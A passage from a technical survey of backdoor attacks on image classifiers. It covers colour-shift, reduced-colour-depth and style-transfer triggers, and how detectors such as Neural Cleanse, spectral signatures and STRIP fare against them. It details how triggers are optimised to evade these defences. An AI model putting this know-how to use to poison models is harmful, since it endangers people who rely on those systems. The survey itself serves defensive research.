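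Later results were mixed. Wang and colleagues found that the method quickly lowered their traffic-sign model's accuracy. Li, Zhai and colleagues left out the fine-tuning because even one pass over the data could bring the backdoor back. In their test with the noise trigger, pruning removed the backdoor from one network but cut its clean accuracy from 89.9% to 46.9%. In their other network, the attack success rate fell to 1.6% and accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 87.8%, so their conclusion that the method fails against this trigger seems too harsh.

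All three triggers in the original tests were fixed patterns. A classifier doesn't otherwise need a neuron that detects one particular pair of sunglasses, so it's plausible that training puts the backdoor in a spare one. But the classifier already has neurons for colours, textures and the positions of edges, and these are active on clean images. A backdoor that responds to a sepia tone or a smile could be a new combination of these existing signals. The defender could then remove it only by removing neurons that the classifier needs. This isn't guaranteed, because a slight warp leaves traces of resampling that clean images don't have, and a spare neuron might learn to detect those.

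### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

A defender who has the training set can search it for the poisoned images. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) does this using the activations of a network trained on the suspect data. The method requires an upper limit ε on the number of poisoned images.

1. Train a network on the whole training set.
2. For all images with the same label, record the activations in a late layer as a list of numbers, and subtract the average list.
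3. Find the direction v in which these lists vary the most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds them.
4. Give each image an outlier score, the square of its component along v.
5. Delete the 1.5 × ε images with the highest scores, do the same for every other label, and train a new network on what remains.

Suppose 100 images have the label "truck". Along v, the 95 real trucks have the value 0 and the five poisoned frogs have the value 10, so the average is 0.5. Each truck scores 0.5² = 0.25 and each frog scores 9.5² = 90.25. With ε = 5, the defender deletes about seven images, which removes all five frogs and two trucks.

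Real activations are more spread out, so the two groups may overlap. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates them almost completely if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here the two μ are the groups' average activations, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is now the poisoned share of the class. To meet the condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at a share of 5% and about 24σ apart at 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize its constants. Even so, a smaller poisoned share is harder to detect.

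The experiments used CIFAR-10 and small marks, such as one coloured pixel, with as few as 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. In one case, adding planes with a grey pixel, labelled "bird", to the real birds raised the largest singular value of the network's features from 1,194 to 1,613 and changed the second and third much less. The same calculation on the raw pixels did not reveal the poisoned images, because ordinary photographs vary too much. During training, the network amplifies whatever helps it predict the label, including the grey pixel.

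*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the same kind of separation. The defender groups images that have the same label by how similar their activations are, instead of scoring them along one direction. If the network labels real trucks and triggered frogs "truck" for different reasons, they should end up in different groups.

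Both methods therefore require the poisoned images to resemble one another in the network's activations. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) states that the spectral signatures method relies on the trigger introducing a consistent feature shared by all poisoned images. Whether a trigger meets this requirement depends little on whether it is additive. A warp changes the pixels of every image differently, but if the network turns all those changes into one strong "warped" signal, the poisoned images' activations still share a direction. A non-additive trigger escapes detection only if its effect on the activations varies from image to image, or is small compared with the normal variation in the class. The second case seems likely for a facial attribute. If the trigger is a smile and many clean faces in the target class also smile, the direction that separates smiling from unsmiling faces does not separate poisoned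 from clean ones.

### Heatmaps

Heatmaps show which parts of an image affected the classifier's decision. In a saliency map, each pixel's brightness shows how much the predicted label's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, weights each channel of a late convolutional layer by its influence on the label's score and adds the channels up, which gives a coarser map. A defender looks for images in which a small region away from the main object determines the label.

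Li, Zhai and colleagues drew saliency maps for CIFAR-10 images with a patch. The bright area was mostly on the patch, and the outline of the object hardly showed. When they shrank the image so that the backdoor no longer responded, the object became bright again.

Detectors such as SentiNet, which look for the image regions that most influence a prediction, assume that the trigger occupies a small area. Gao and colleagues note that large triggers can evade SentiNet. A colour shift, a style or a warp changes the whole image, and the network may pick up the evidence along the edges of the object, which a clean classifier also uses. A facial attribute can be local, but a saliency map that highlights the mouth of a smiling person looks normal for a face classifier.

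### Changing the image before classification

The simplest defence is to alter every image slightly before it reaches the model, in the hope of breaking the trigger. Li, Zhai and colleagues studied which alterations work against a 3 by 3 patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. Shifting the patch alone by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the patch also weakened the attack, but brightening it did not.

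A defender who doesn't know where a patch is can still move it by transforming the whole image. Li and colleagues tried flipping the image left to right. They also tried a method they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by up to four pixels and adds a black border of random width around it. They compared both with adding random noise and randomly changing the colours. The table gives the attack success rates for a ResNet-34 network and, for BadNets, the accuracy on clean images.

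| Alteration | BadNets | Blended patch | Clean-label attack | Clean accuracy (BadNets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% | 94.1% |
| Flip | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% | 91.4% |
| Strong noise | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 36.4% |
| Strong change of hue | 100% | 100% | 99.1% | 88.5% |
| Strong change of brightness | 100% | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.4% |

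The flip failed against the clean-label attack because that trigger is symmetrical. The noise didn't stop the backdoor, even though it was strong enough to ruin the classifier. Li and colleagues suggest that noise and colour changes barely alter how the trigger looks, whereas a flip or ShrinkPad changes its position, which the network has learned along with the pattern. They therefore recommend spatial changes.

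An attacker can prepare for this by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training. When Li and colleagues did so, the attack success rate under ShrinkPad was at least 98.7% for BadNets and the blended patch, and at least 90.9% for the clean-label attack. The defence worked again only if the defender shrank the image by more than the attacker had.

In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme ran a similar test on a face recogniser with 2,622 identities, one of the two models with optimised triggers that Wang and colleagues had examined. Its trigger is a patterned square in the bottom right corner, which worked on 89% of faces. Pasquini and Böhme altered only the square, before pasting it into the photograph. Moving the square or covering part of it weakened the attack the most. Shrinking it weakened the attack far more than enlarging it, and changing its sharpness had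 almost no effect.

But this backdoor was more tolerant of changes to its trigger than the one in CIFAR-10. Moving the square towards the centre of the picture, or increasing its contrast, raised the success rate. The rate stayed at or above 50% under every alteration too slight to see. The trigger also worked when eight volunteers held a printed copy in front of a webcam, though the model was usually less confident. This backdoor may have been more tolerant because the images were larger, or because the attacker had tailored the trigger to the network. The experiment changed only the trigger, so it shows what happens when a trigger is badly placed or partly hidden, but is weaker evidence of how well a defence that alters whole images would work.

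Attack success rate can include mistakes that the trigger didn't cause. For a second model in the same study, which estimates a person's age, the rate never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely covered. The model was only about 55% accurate before it was poisoned, and afterwards nearly all its mistakes went to the target label.

Spatial alterations do little against a trigger that has no position. A sepia photograph is still sepia after a flip, and a smiling face still smiles. A change of colour might work better against these triggers, at least if it happens to undo the attacker's change. Warps are more likely to be sensitive to spatial alterations. A flip reverses the direction in which a warp moves the pixels, and ShrinkPad moves parts of the image by up to four pixels, far more than a slight warp does. An attacker could probably restore the success rate by including such alterations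 in training, as with patches.

### Which transformations break which assumptions

The last column of the table follows from how each method works, and a particular backdoor may behave differently.

| Method | Assumption | Transformations that break it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small fixed mask and pattern can force the target label | Warps, styles and facial attributes, which have no fixed pattern; colour changes, which need a large mask |
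| STRIP | The trigger works on any image and survives blending with another | Warps and styles; colour changes less clearly |
| Fine-pruning | The neurons that detect the trigger are idle on clean images | Colours, styles and facial attributes that the classifier already detects; warps less clearly |
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Poisoned images share a strong signal inside the network | Facial attributes that are common in the target class; any transformation whose internal effect varies or is weak |
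| Heatmaps | A small, out-of-place region determines the label | Colour changes, styles and warps, which cover the whole image; facial attributes, which look in place |
| Flipping or shrinking the image | The trigger must keep its position and size | Colour changes, styles and most facial attributes |

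## Colour shifts, photo filters and reduced colour depth

An attacker can recolour a whole image with a ready-made photo filter. Early examples were the Instagram filters Nashville and Gotham, which entered backdoor research with the 2019 work on ABS, a detector that can also search for them. A basic filter is a fixed table that maps each colour to a new one. It might turn mid-grey slightly yellow, make dark colours bluer and leave white unchanged. Pixels of the same colour change in the same way wherever they are, so the residual depends on the colours in the photograph. The attacker applies the filter to some training images and gives them the target label, as in BadNets.

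### Whether people notice a filter

*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested how easily people spot the altered images from 20 published attacks. Computer science students completed 1,526 questionnaires, most of which contained 20 images or pairs of images. When the students saw the original next to a version with the Nashville filter, they noticed a difference 98.6% of the time. When they saw only the filtered image, they called it suspicious 33% to 39% of the time. These rates overstate how visible the filter was, because the students also called 12.5% of clean images suspicious when they had three clean examples for reference, and 23.7% when they had none. By contrast, they noticed local patches about 90% of the time, with or without the original.

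Papers on colour triggers usually measure visibility with three formulas instead of human judges. The first is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change to the pixel values. PSNR is infinite for identical images and falls as the change grows. At a PSNR of 20, the typical change (the square root of the MSE) is 25.5 brightness levels, a tenth of the full scale.

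The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares two images window by window. For a window x in one image and the same window y in the other,

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. If y is x with 25.5 added to every pixel, the variances and the covariance are equal and cancel, so only the brightness terms matter. A window with an average brightness of 100 then scores 0.97, but a dark one with an average of 20 scores 0.74. SSIM is therefore lenient towards an even tint, except in shadows.

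The third measure, LPIPS, is the distance between the activations that the two images produce in a neural network trained earlier on other data. It is 0 for identical images.

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all compare an image with its original, which an inspector may not have. In *Hide and Seek*, the rank correlation between PSNR and the share of students who noticed an attack was −0.82 when students could see the original, but only −0.48 when they saw the altered image alone. For LPIPS, it fell from 0.78 to 0.59. The Nashville filter's average scores were among the worst of all the attacks, with a PSNR of 12.6, an SSIM of 0.72 and an LPIPS of 0.083, yet most students accepted the filtered images when they had no original.

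### How Color Backdoor chooses a shift

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, replaced the ready-made filter with a shift that the attacker can optimise. Each pixel p has three coordinates in some colour system, and the attacker adds the same three numbers to all pixels:

p′ = p + t, where t = (t₁, t₂, t₃)

The trigger consists of three numbers. The main experiments use the LUV colour space, so the trigger is non-additive. The attacker only poisons data and doesn't know which network the victim will train.

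A colour shift must be large enough for the network to learn but small enough to look natural. To score a candidate shift t, Jiang and colleagues apply it to the images they plan to poison and briefly train a stand-in network, called a surrogate, on the poisoned set. A low loss on the poisoned images means the shift is easy to learn. They then add a penalty if the poisoned images differ too much from the originals. The longer journal version, *Rethinking the Design of Backdoor Triggers and Adversarial Perturbations*, sets the limits at a PSNR of at least 20, an SSIM of at least 0.9 and an LPIPS of at most 0.02, all of which the Nashville filter would fail.

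They search for the best shift with particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the scores and no gradients. The search starts with 200 random candidates, each with a random velocity. In each of 20 rounds, every candidate moves according to

v ← 0.1v + 2r₁(own best − t) + 2r₂(swarm's best − t)

t ← t + v

where r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, "own best" is the best shift this candidate has tried, and "swarm's best" is the best that any candidate has tried. To take one coordinate with invented values, suppose t is 0.10, v is 0.02, the candidate's own best is 0.12, the swarm's best is 0.20 and both random numbers are 0.5. The new velocity is 0.002 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.122, so the candidate jumps to 0.222, just past the swarm's best. A candidate within the three limits always beats one outside them.

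The search took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 hours on ImageNet. It scored 200 candidates in each of 20 rounds, or about 4,000 scores in total. If it computed them one at a time, each score took about 1.6 seconds on CIFAR-10. The surrogates can't have learned much in that time, but a rough ranking seems to be enough.

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack gave these results:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoor | Attack success rate |
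|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 96.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 93.4% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet | 71.7% | 69.1% | 98.2% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet, although the journal version gives the accuracy without a backdoor as 70.9%, which would make the drop smaller. At a 3% poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded at least 93% of the time on every dataset.

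Using a colour shift contributes more to the attack's success than optimising the shift. Attacks with randomly chosen shifts succeeded 92.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 83% and 92% of the time on the other datasets. An exhaustive grid search did slightly better than the swarm search on three of the four datasets, but took about three times as long.

The choice of colour system doesn't matter much either. *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023) reports results for six systems on four datasets, and 23 of the 24 success rates are above 90%. Two of the systems, RGB and YCbCr (which separates brightness from colour), give a strictly additive trigger. These two had the lowest success rates on CIFAR-10, 90.3% and 93.5%, but the pattern doesn't hold on the other datasets. So the network seems to learn an additive tint about as readily as a non-additive one.

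### Resizing, cropping and compression

Image processing that breaks other triggers mostly leaves an even shift in place. When software resizes an image, each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1. If every old pixel has the shift t, then

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ + t) = Σ wᵢpᵢ + t

so the new pixel has it too. Cropping removes pixels but doesn't change the colour of those that remain, and flipping only moves them. For a shift in LUV the equation is only approximate, because software normally averages RGB values, but neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and the error is small.

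Jiang and colleagues tested this against three defences. The first was ShrinkPad, which they set to shrink each test image by 2 pixels. DeepSweep briefly retrains the model on altered images and alters the test images too. The third defence compresses each test image as a JPEG at a quality setting of 75. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for their attack and five of the eight others they tested:

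| Trigger | No defence | DeepSweep | ShrinkPad | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100.0% | 54.6% | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Blended | 96.0% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 16.7% |
| WaNet (warp) | 96.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| ReFool (reflection) | 92.5% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 44.6% |
| Instagram filter | 99.1% | 85.6% | 92.6% | 23.2% |
| Colour shift | 97.6% | 87.6% | 93.6% | 96.9% |

Jiang and colleagues write that common image transformations easily defeat filter and reflection triggers. Their results support this only for JPEG compression. Under DeepSweep and ShrinkPad, both triggers did about as well as the colour shift. WaNet's warp lost much of its effect under all three defences, but this varies by dataset. According to the *Appendix for Color Backdoor*, WaNet's success rate under ShrinkPad was 15.8% on CIFAR-100 and 99.1% on GTSRB. The reflection also survived JPEG compression on GTSRB,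 with a success rate of 87.9%.

JPEG divides an image into small blocks, stores each as an average plus increasingly fine detail, and mostly discards the fine detail. An even colour shift survives because it changes the averages. It is less clear why the filter failed, since it also changes the average colours. The network may have learned some finer trace of the filter that compression removes. Jiang and colleagues attribute the shift's success to their search, which they say looks for robust triggers. But the search scores triggers only on the surrogate's training loss and the similarity to the original image, and never applies any of these defences.

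The attackers ran these tests themselves and chose the defence settings. For example, their ShrinkPad setting shrank images by only 2 pixels, whereas Li, Zhai and colleagues used up to 4. A stronger setting would probably have made little difference to the colour shift, for the reasons given above, but it might have weakened the older attacks.

### Results against standard detectors

Jiang and colleagues also tested the best-known general defences. Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored model an anomaly index below 2, close to that of a clean model, as one would expect for a trigger that needs a mask over the whole image. After fine-pruning had removed enough neurons to lower clean accuracy by 8 percentage points, the attack success rate was still higher than the clean accuracy. Spectral signatures gave similar scores to 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images.

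The STRIP result is more surprising, because triggered and clean images had very similar entropy distributions even though half of an even tint survives blending. Jiang and colleagues conclude that blending destroys the trigger, but half the shift may instead be too weak to activate the backdoor, since the search keeps the full shift small.

Two kinds of heatmap gave different results for the same attack. Grad-CAM highlighted the centre of the image with or without the trigger, so it would not have helped a defender. LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes, highlighted the object in a clean image and the whole image in a triggered one. Jiang and colleagues present this difference as an explanation of how the attack works, but a defender might also be able to use it as a warning sign. They show only single examples, so it isn't clear how reliable it is.

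A defender who suspects a colour trigger can add a random colour shift to every test image. This worked when the random shift was in the opposite direction to the attacker's, but otherwise it did little or even strengthened the trigger. In the journal version, random shifts of up to 0.2 in each coordinate reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 64.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 72.6%. Storing colours with fewer bits was even less useful. At 2 bits per channel, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time, and clean accuracy fell to 38.6%.

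The best defence in the journal version converts each test image to greyscale and then recolours it with a second network, DDColor. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate to between 4.2% and 7.3%. Clean accuracy was 87.5% when DDColor was trained on the clean version of CIFAR-10, 85.4% when it was trained on the poisoned version, and 76.1% when it was trained on other photographs.

An attacker might get around conversion to grey by changing only the brightness, which the conversion preserves. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, but they attacked MNIST, whose images have no colour, by shifting the brightness alone, and had a 100% success rate. The low figures for grey conversion therefore apply to an attacker who did not expect it.

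### Lenses, lamps and RGB filters

A colour trigger is easy to produce in the physical world because the attacker doesn't have to edit any pixels. Jiang and colleagues photographed a stop sign through three coloured lenses, imitating an attacker who puts a lens on a car's camera, and the backdoor activated between 96.3% and 98.7% of the time. They also lit objects with a phone's flashlight and reported a success rate above 98% for a model trained on ImageNet photographs. A flashlight brightens nearby surfaces more than distant ones, so it doesn't shift the whole image evenly. Its success suggests that the trigger doesn't have to be exact.

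Gong, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the attack in *Kaleidoscope* for such physical uses. Their trigger is a filter on the red, green and blue channels, tailored to the model. Two extra terms in the loss function keep the filtered images natural and limit the distortion. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a small subset of ImageNet and a collection of flower photographs. In physical tests with different lighting and camera angles, it succeeded more than 84% of the time. That is lower than the figures for the lenses, but the conditions varied more, so the two attacks are hard to compare. Gong and colleagues also report that the attack withstands spectral signatures, STRIP and MNTD, a detector that trains a classifier to recognise backdoored ones.

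### Fewer colour levels

Instead of moving the colours, an attacker can reduce their number. Images normally use 8 bits per colour channel, which gives 256 levels. Wang, Zhai and Ma, in *BppAttack*, round every value to the nearest of 2ᵈ evenly spaced levels:

T(x) = round(x / 255 × (2ᵈ − 1)) / (2ᵈ − 1) × 255

The bit depth d is normally 5, which leaves 32 levels per colour channel, about 8.2 apart. Rounding to the nearest level changes 100 to 99 and 104 to 107. The residuals, −1 and +3, depend on the original value, so the trigger is non-additive. Rounding alone changes no value by more than about 4.

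Rounding can produce visible bands in smooth areas such as the sky. To hide these, Wang, Zhai and Ma use dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the value 102. The first rounds down to 98.7, which is 3.3 too dark. Standard dithering adds 7/16 of that error to the next pixel, raising it to 103.4, which rounds up to 106.9. The area becomes a mixture of slightly darker and slightly lighter pixels whose average stays close to 102.

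Such a small change is hard for a network to learn, so the attacker controls training. During training, Wang, Zhai and Ma also calculate noise that pushes images towards the target label, and use the noisy images as examples that must not trigger the backdoor. This is meant to make the network respond to the reduced colours and not to noise in general.

When every triggered image had the same target, the attack success rate was between 99.8% and 99.99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. Clean accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points below that of a model without a backdoor. In the all-to-all version, the success rate on CelebA was 78.7% and clean accuracy was 78.8%, so the trigger failed about as often as the network misclassified clean images. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked at colour depths of up to 6 bits and weakened at 7, where the trigger barely changes the image.

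After explaining how the attack works, Wang, Zhai and Ma also asked 40 people to tell 25 clean traffic signs from their triggered copies. They misjudged 50.7% of the triggered images and 48.1% of the clean ones, which is no better than guessing. For WaNet, the figures were 42.0% and 21.8%. The signs were 32 by 32 pixels, and people might do better with larger photographs.

A follow-up experiment by Wang, Zhai and Ma suggests that Neural Cleanse missed their backdoor because of the special training with noisy images. When they planted the same trigger with ordinary training, Neural Cleanse flagged the model. They had at first attributed the miss to the trigger, whose pixel changes differ from image to image. An attacker who could only poison data could not use this training, and would therefore have a weaker version of the attack, perhaps one that a standard detector can find.

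One suggested defence is to check the colour depth of incoming images. This should be easy for uncompressed files, because a triggered image has at most 32 values per channel. A defender who instead reduced the colour depth of all images, hoping to destroy hidden triggers, might activate this one.

### Training with random colour changes

Developers often change the colours of training images at random, a form of data augmentation, so that the network learns to recognise a truck in any light. This might also teach the network to ignore a colour trigger.

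In ordinary training with labels, random colour changes weaken these triggers only modestly. Jiang and colleagues varied hue and saturation by up to 30% during training on CIFAR-10. The success rate of the LUV shift fell from 97.6% to 91.1%. The HSV shift had the largest drop, from 94.3% to 81.6%, presumably because the augmentation changed two of its three coordinates. Jiang and colleagues explain that the random changes spread out the colours of both clean and triggered images, but the two groups remain distinct. Learning this difference also helps the network fit the labels, since the trigger still predicts the target label.

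Self-supervised learning trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, on unlabelled images. Usually, the algorithm makes two randomly altered copies of each image and adjusts the encoder until their embeddings are similar. The alterations normally include colour changes and conversion to greyscale. Somebody else can then train a small classifier on the embeddings of a few labelled images.

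Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* that a perfect encoder of this kind can't contain a backdoor whose trigger is one of the alterations. For a perfect encoder F, F(A₁(x)) = F(A₂(x)) for every image x and every pair of alterations A₁ and A₂. If the trigger T is one of these alterations, then F(T(x)) = F(A(x)) for any harmless alteration A. A photo of a frog with the trigger therefore has the same embedding as the same photo with slightly different lighting, and no classifier that uses the embeddings can give them different labels.

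Real encoders are imperfect, and an attacker who controls training can deliberately make them more so. The theorem therefore can't show that an attack will fail in practice. However, when Zhang and colleagues used three triggers (a filter, WaNet and ISSBA's hidden noise) in a standard attack on encoders, all three did worse than in ordinary classifiers. WaNet warps images rather than changing their colour, and the encoder had difficulty telling the warped images from randomly altered ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that encoders learn to ignore the alterations used in training and most other slight changes.

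The INACTIVE attack optimises a trigger to differ from the random alterations used in training the encoder. One term in its loss function pushes triggered images away from randomly altered ones in hue, saturation, value and lightness. A second makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of the target class, and a third keeps the trigger hard to see. The attack succeeded 99.1% of the time on average, with a PSNR of 41, which corresponds to a typical change of about two brightness levels. The attacker must control the encoder's training and know which alterations its original developers used, so colour augmentation may still hinder weaker attackers.

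Attackers who only poison the data have had less consistent results. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) presents CTRL, an attack designed to survive the alterations made to images during training. It converts an image to YCbCr, changes some of its frequencies, and converts it back. These conversions are linear, so if the attacker adds the same amounts to the same frequencies every time, the trigger is a faint additive pattern. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 61.9% for CTRL with one training method on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) reports that CTRL's success rate collapses if the victim also blurs images at random, whereas an optimised trigger still works 99.1% of the time. Blurring removes fine patterns but hardly affects an even tint, so a developer guarding against both would need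 to vary colour and sharpness.

### The colour of an added object

The colour of a patch or accessory also affects a backdoor, though this is separate from recolouring the image. In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) studied the effect of trigger colour in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Two of the ten participants were malicious and used an image-editing model to add black or white masks and sunglasses to photographs of faces, to make a classifier confuse black and blond hair.

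The trigger worked better when its colour resembled the target hair colour. A white mask made the model label black hair as blond 91.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for a black mask. The black mask was better at making the model label blond hair as black, with a rate of 99.9% compared with 91.3% for the white mask. Herath and colleagues put the benefit at about 3 to 7 percentage points, though it was 8.6 for the change from blond to black. In both versions the backdoor responds to an object on the face, and the rest of the photograph keeps its colours.

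## Image style as a trigger

Style transfer automatically changes an image's colours, textures and edges but leaves its objects in place. For example, it can make a photograph of a street look like a Van Gogh painting without moving the buildings or cars. An attacker can use the new style as a trigger. This trigger is non-additive because the change to each pixel depends on the picture around it. For the same reason, it can't be written as a fixed table of colours, as a basic photo filter can.

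### Copying the style of one picture

The original method, neural style transfer, combines the content of one picture with the style of another. It passes both through a network that has already learned to recognise objects. To describe the style, it computes a Gram matrix from the activations of a layer:

Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k. If channel i responds to yellow and channel j to curved strokes, Mᵢⱼ is large when the picture has many yellow curved strokes. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which features occur together but not where. An optimiser then changes the pixels of the photograph until its Gram matrices resemble those of the painting, while keeping the activations that describe the content close to their original values.

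### CycleGAN

A single painting may be a poor guide to a style. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, presented CycleGAN, which learns a style from a whole collection, such as 400 works by Van Gogh. It doesn't need a painting and a photograph of the same scene. To turn ordinary photos into sunrise photos, it trains four networks together:

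- a generator G, which turns an ordinary photo x into a sunrise photo
- a generator F, which turns a sunrise photo y into an ordinary one
- a discriminator D_Y, which estimates the probability that a sunrise photo is real and not made by G
- a discriminator D_X, which does the same for ordinary photos

G and D_Y compete over the adversarial loss:

L_GAN = E[log D_Y(y)] + E[log(1 − D_Y(G(x)))]

E is the average over the images. D_Y is trained to raise the sum and G to lower it. If D_Y assigns a fake sunrise a 0.1 probability of being real, the second term is log 0.9 = −0.11. If G improves until D_Y assigns its fakes a probability of 0.9, the term falls to log 0.1 = −2.30. F and D_X are trained against each other in the same way.

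This loss rewards G for making convincing sunrises, but not for keeping the content of the photo. G could turn every photo into the same beach. Zhu and colleagues therefore require that an image translated into the other style and back returns to itself, as an English sentence should after translation into French and back. The cycle consistency loss measures how far the result is from the original:

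L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute differences. If a row of pixels (40, 80, 120, 160) comes back as (42, 79, 120, 157), the loss is 2 + 1 + 0 + 3 = 6. If G produced the same beach for every photo, F would have no way to recover each original, and the loss would be far higher. Zhu and colleagues gave this loss ten times the weight of the adversarial losses. When they trained the network without it on street photos and maps of the objects in them, the network produced the same map for every photo.

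CycleGAN often succeeds at changing colour and texture but rarely at changing shape. When Zhu and colleagues tried to turn dogs into cats, the pictures hardly changed. This limitation is useful to an attacker because a restyled stop sign keeps its octagonal outline.

The generators may also change an image's tint unnecessarily. Zhu and colleagues found that a generator trained to turn Monet's paintings into photographs often turned daytime scenes into sunsets, since neither loss penalises this. They added an identity loss, which penalises a generator for altering an image that already has the desired style. Cheng and colleagues also used this loss in the attack described next. But it applies only to images already in the target style, so it doesn't prevent a sunrise generator from recolouring ordinary photos.

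### Sunrise as a trigger

Cheng and colleagues call their attack DFST, for "deep feature space trojan". They trained a CycleGAN on 250 sunrise pictures from a public weather dataset and a tenth of the images from each class of the victim's dataset. They used the generator that adds the sunrise style to restyle some of the training images, gave these the target label, and trained the classifier on them and the clean images. On CIFAR-10 they restyled 100 images per class, a poisoning rate of 2%.

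The experiments covered attacks on nine classifiers. NiN, VGG and the ResNets are network designs, and VGG-Face is a dataset of faces. The experiments used only 20 people from VGG-Face and ten classes from ImageNet, which makes the task much easier than sorting images into 1,000 classes. The last column of the table shows the share of restyled images that the original model, without a backdoor, still labelled correctly.

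| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Restyled images recognised by the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NiN | 91.4% | 91.6% | 97.8% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 92.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet32 | 91.8% | 92.2% | 98.5% | 58% |
| GTSRB, NiN | 96.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% | 58% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 97.3% | 96.6% | 98.9% | 88% |
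| GTSRB, ResNet32 | 96.7% | 96.9% | 99.9% | 79% |
| VGG-Face, VGG | 83.1% | 80.7% | 85.2% | 81% |
| VGG-Face, ResNet50 | 81.9% | 79.4% | 92.0% | 74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 91.2% | 90.4% | 99.0% | 65% |

Each test used 200 images, so a success rate of 98% is uncertain by about 2 percentage points, and a rate of 85% by about 5. Clean accuracy barely changed except on the faces, where it fell by about 2.5 points.

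Cheng and colleagues present the last column as evidence that the attack is stealthy, because the original models can "still largely recognize" the restyled images. But the NiN network on CIFAR-10 recognised 91% of clean images and only 55% of restyled ones, so the new style hides or alters much of what the classifier uses. They argue that some loss is reasonable because the models had never seen the sunrise style. That may well be true, but it makes the test weak evidence of how natural the images look to people. In the same test, the models recognised 16% to 68% of images with an Instagram filter and 41% to 67% of images with an added reflection. Eight of the nine models recognised more images in the sunrise style than with either of these changes, while the ImageNet model recognised slightly fewer.

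### The purple shortcut

The attackers intended the sunrise style to be the trigger, but ordinary training only requires the network to find some difference between the restyled and clean images. The restyled images were also slightly purple, and the network learned to detect the tint instead. When Cheng and colleagues applied a simple purple filter to clean images, without adding any other features of a sunrise, the backdoor also activated.

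The shortcut undoes much of the benefit of a complicated trigger. An outsider could activate the backdoor with a purple filter instead of the attacker's generator, and a detector doesn't need to reconstruct the generator. ABS looks for single neurons that can force a label and tries to build a trigger from them. It found a simple colour transformation equivalent to the purple filter. At this stage it detected five of the nine models: all three on CIFAR-10, and NiN and VGG on GTSRB.

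The way an attacker makes a trigger doesn't determine what the network learns from it. The restyled images don't differ from the originals by a fixed pattern, but the backdoor in these models responded to a colour change that a short formula can express.

### Training the shortcut away

Cheng and colleagues remove the shortcut with a process they call controlled detoxification, which makes simple features useless for predicting the target label. Each round has three steps.

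The method first finds the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger. It runs clean images and their restyled copies through the model and compares each neuron's activations. A neuron counts as compromised if its activation rises by more than a set fraction of the largest value in its layer and by more than a set multiple of its own clean-image value. In a convolutional layer, a whole channel counts as one neuron.

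Suppose a layer's largest activation is 10, and a neuron counts as compromised if its activation rises by more than 2 and by more than its clean value. (These thresholds are invented.) A neuron that goes from 1 to 6 is compromised. One that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 is not, because the rise is too small. One that goes from 8 to 10.5 is not either, because it was already active on clean images and its rise is less than its clean value.

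The next step is to find out which feature these neurons detect. Cheng and colleagues train another network, the feature injector, to alter clean images so as to reduce

cost = −w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ − w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

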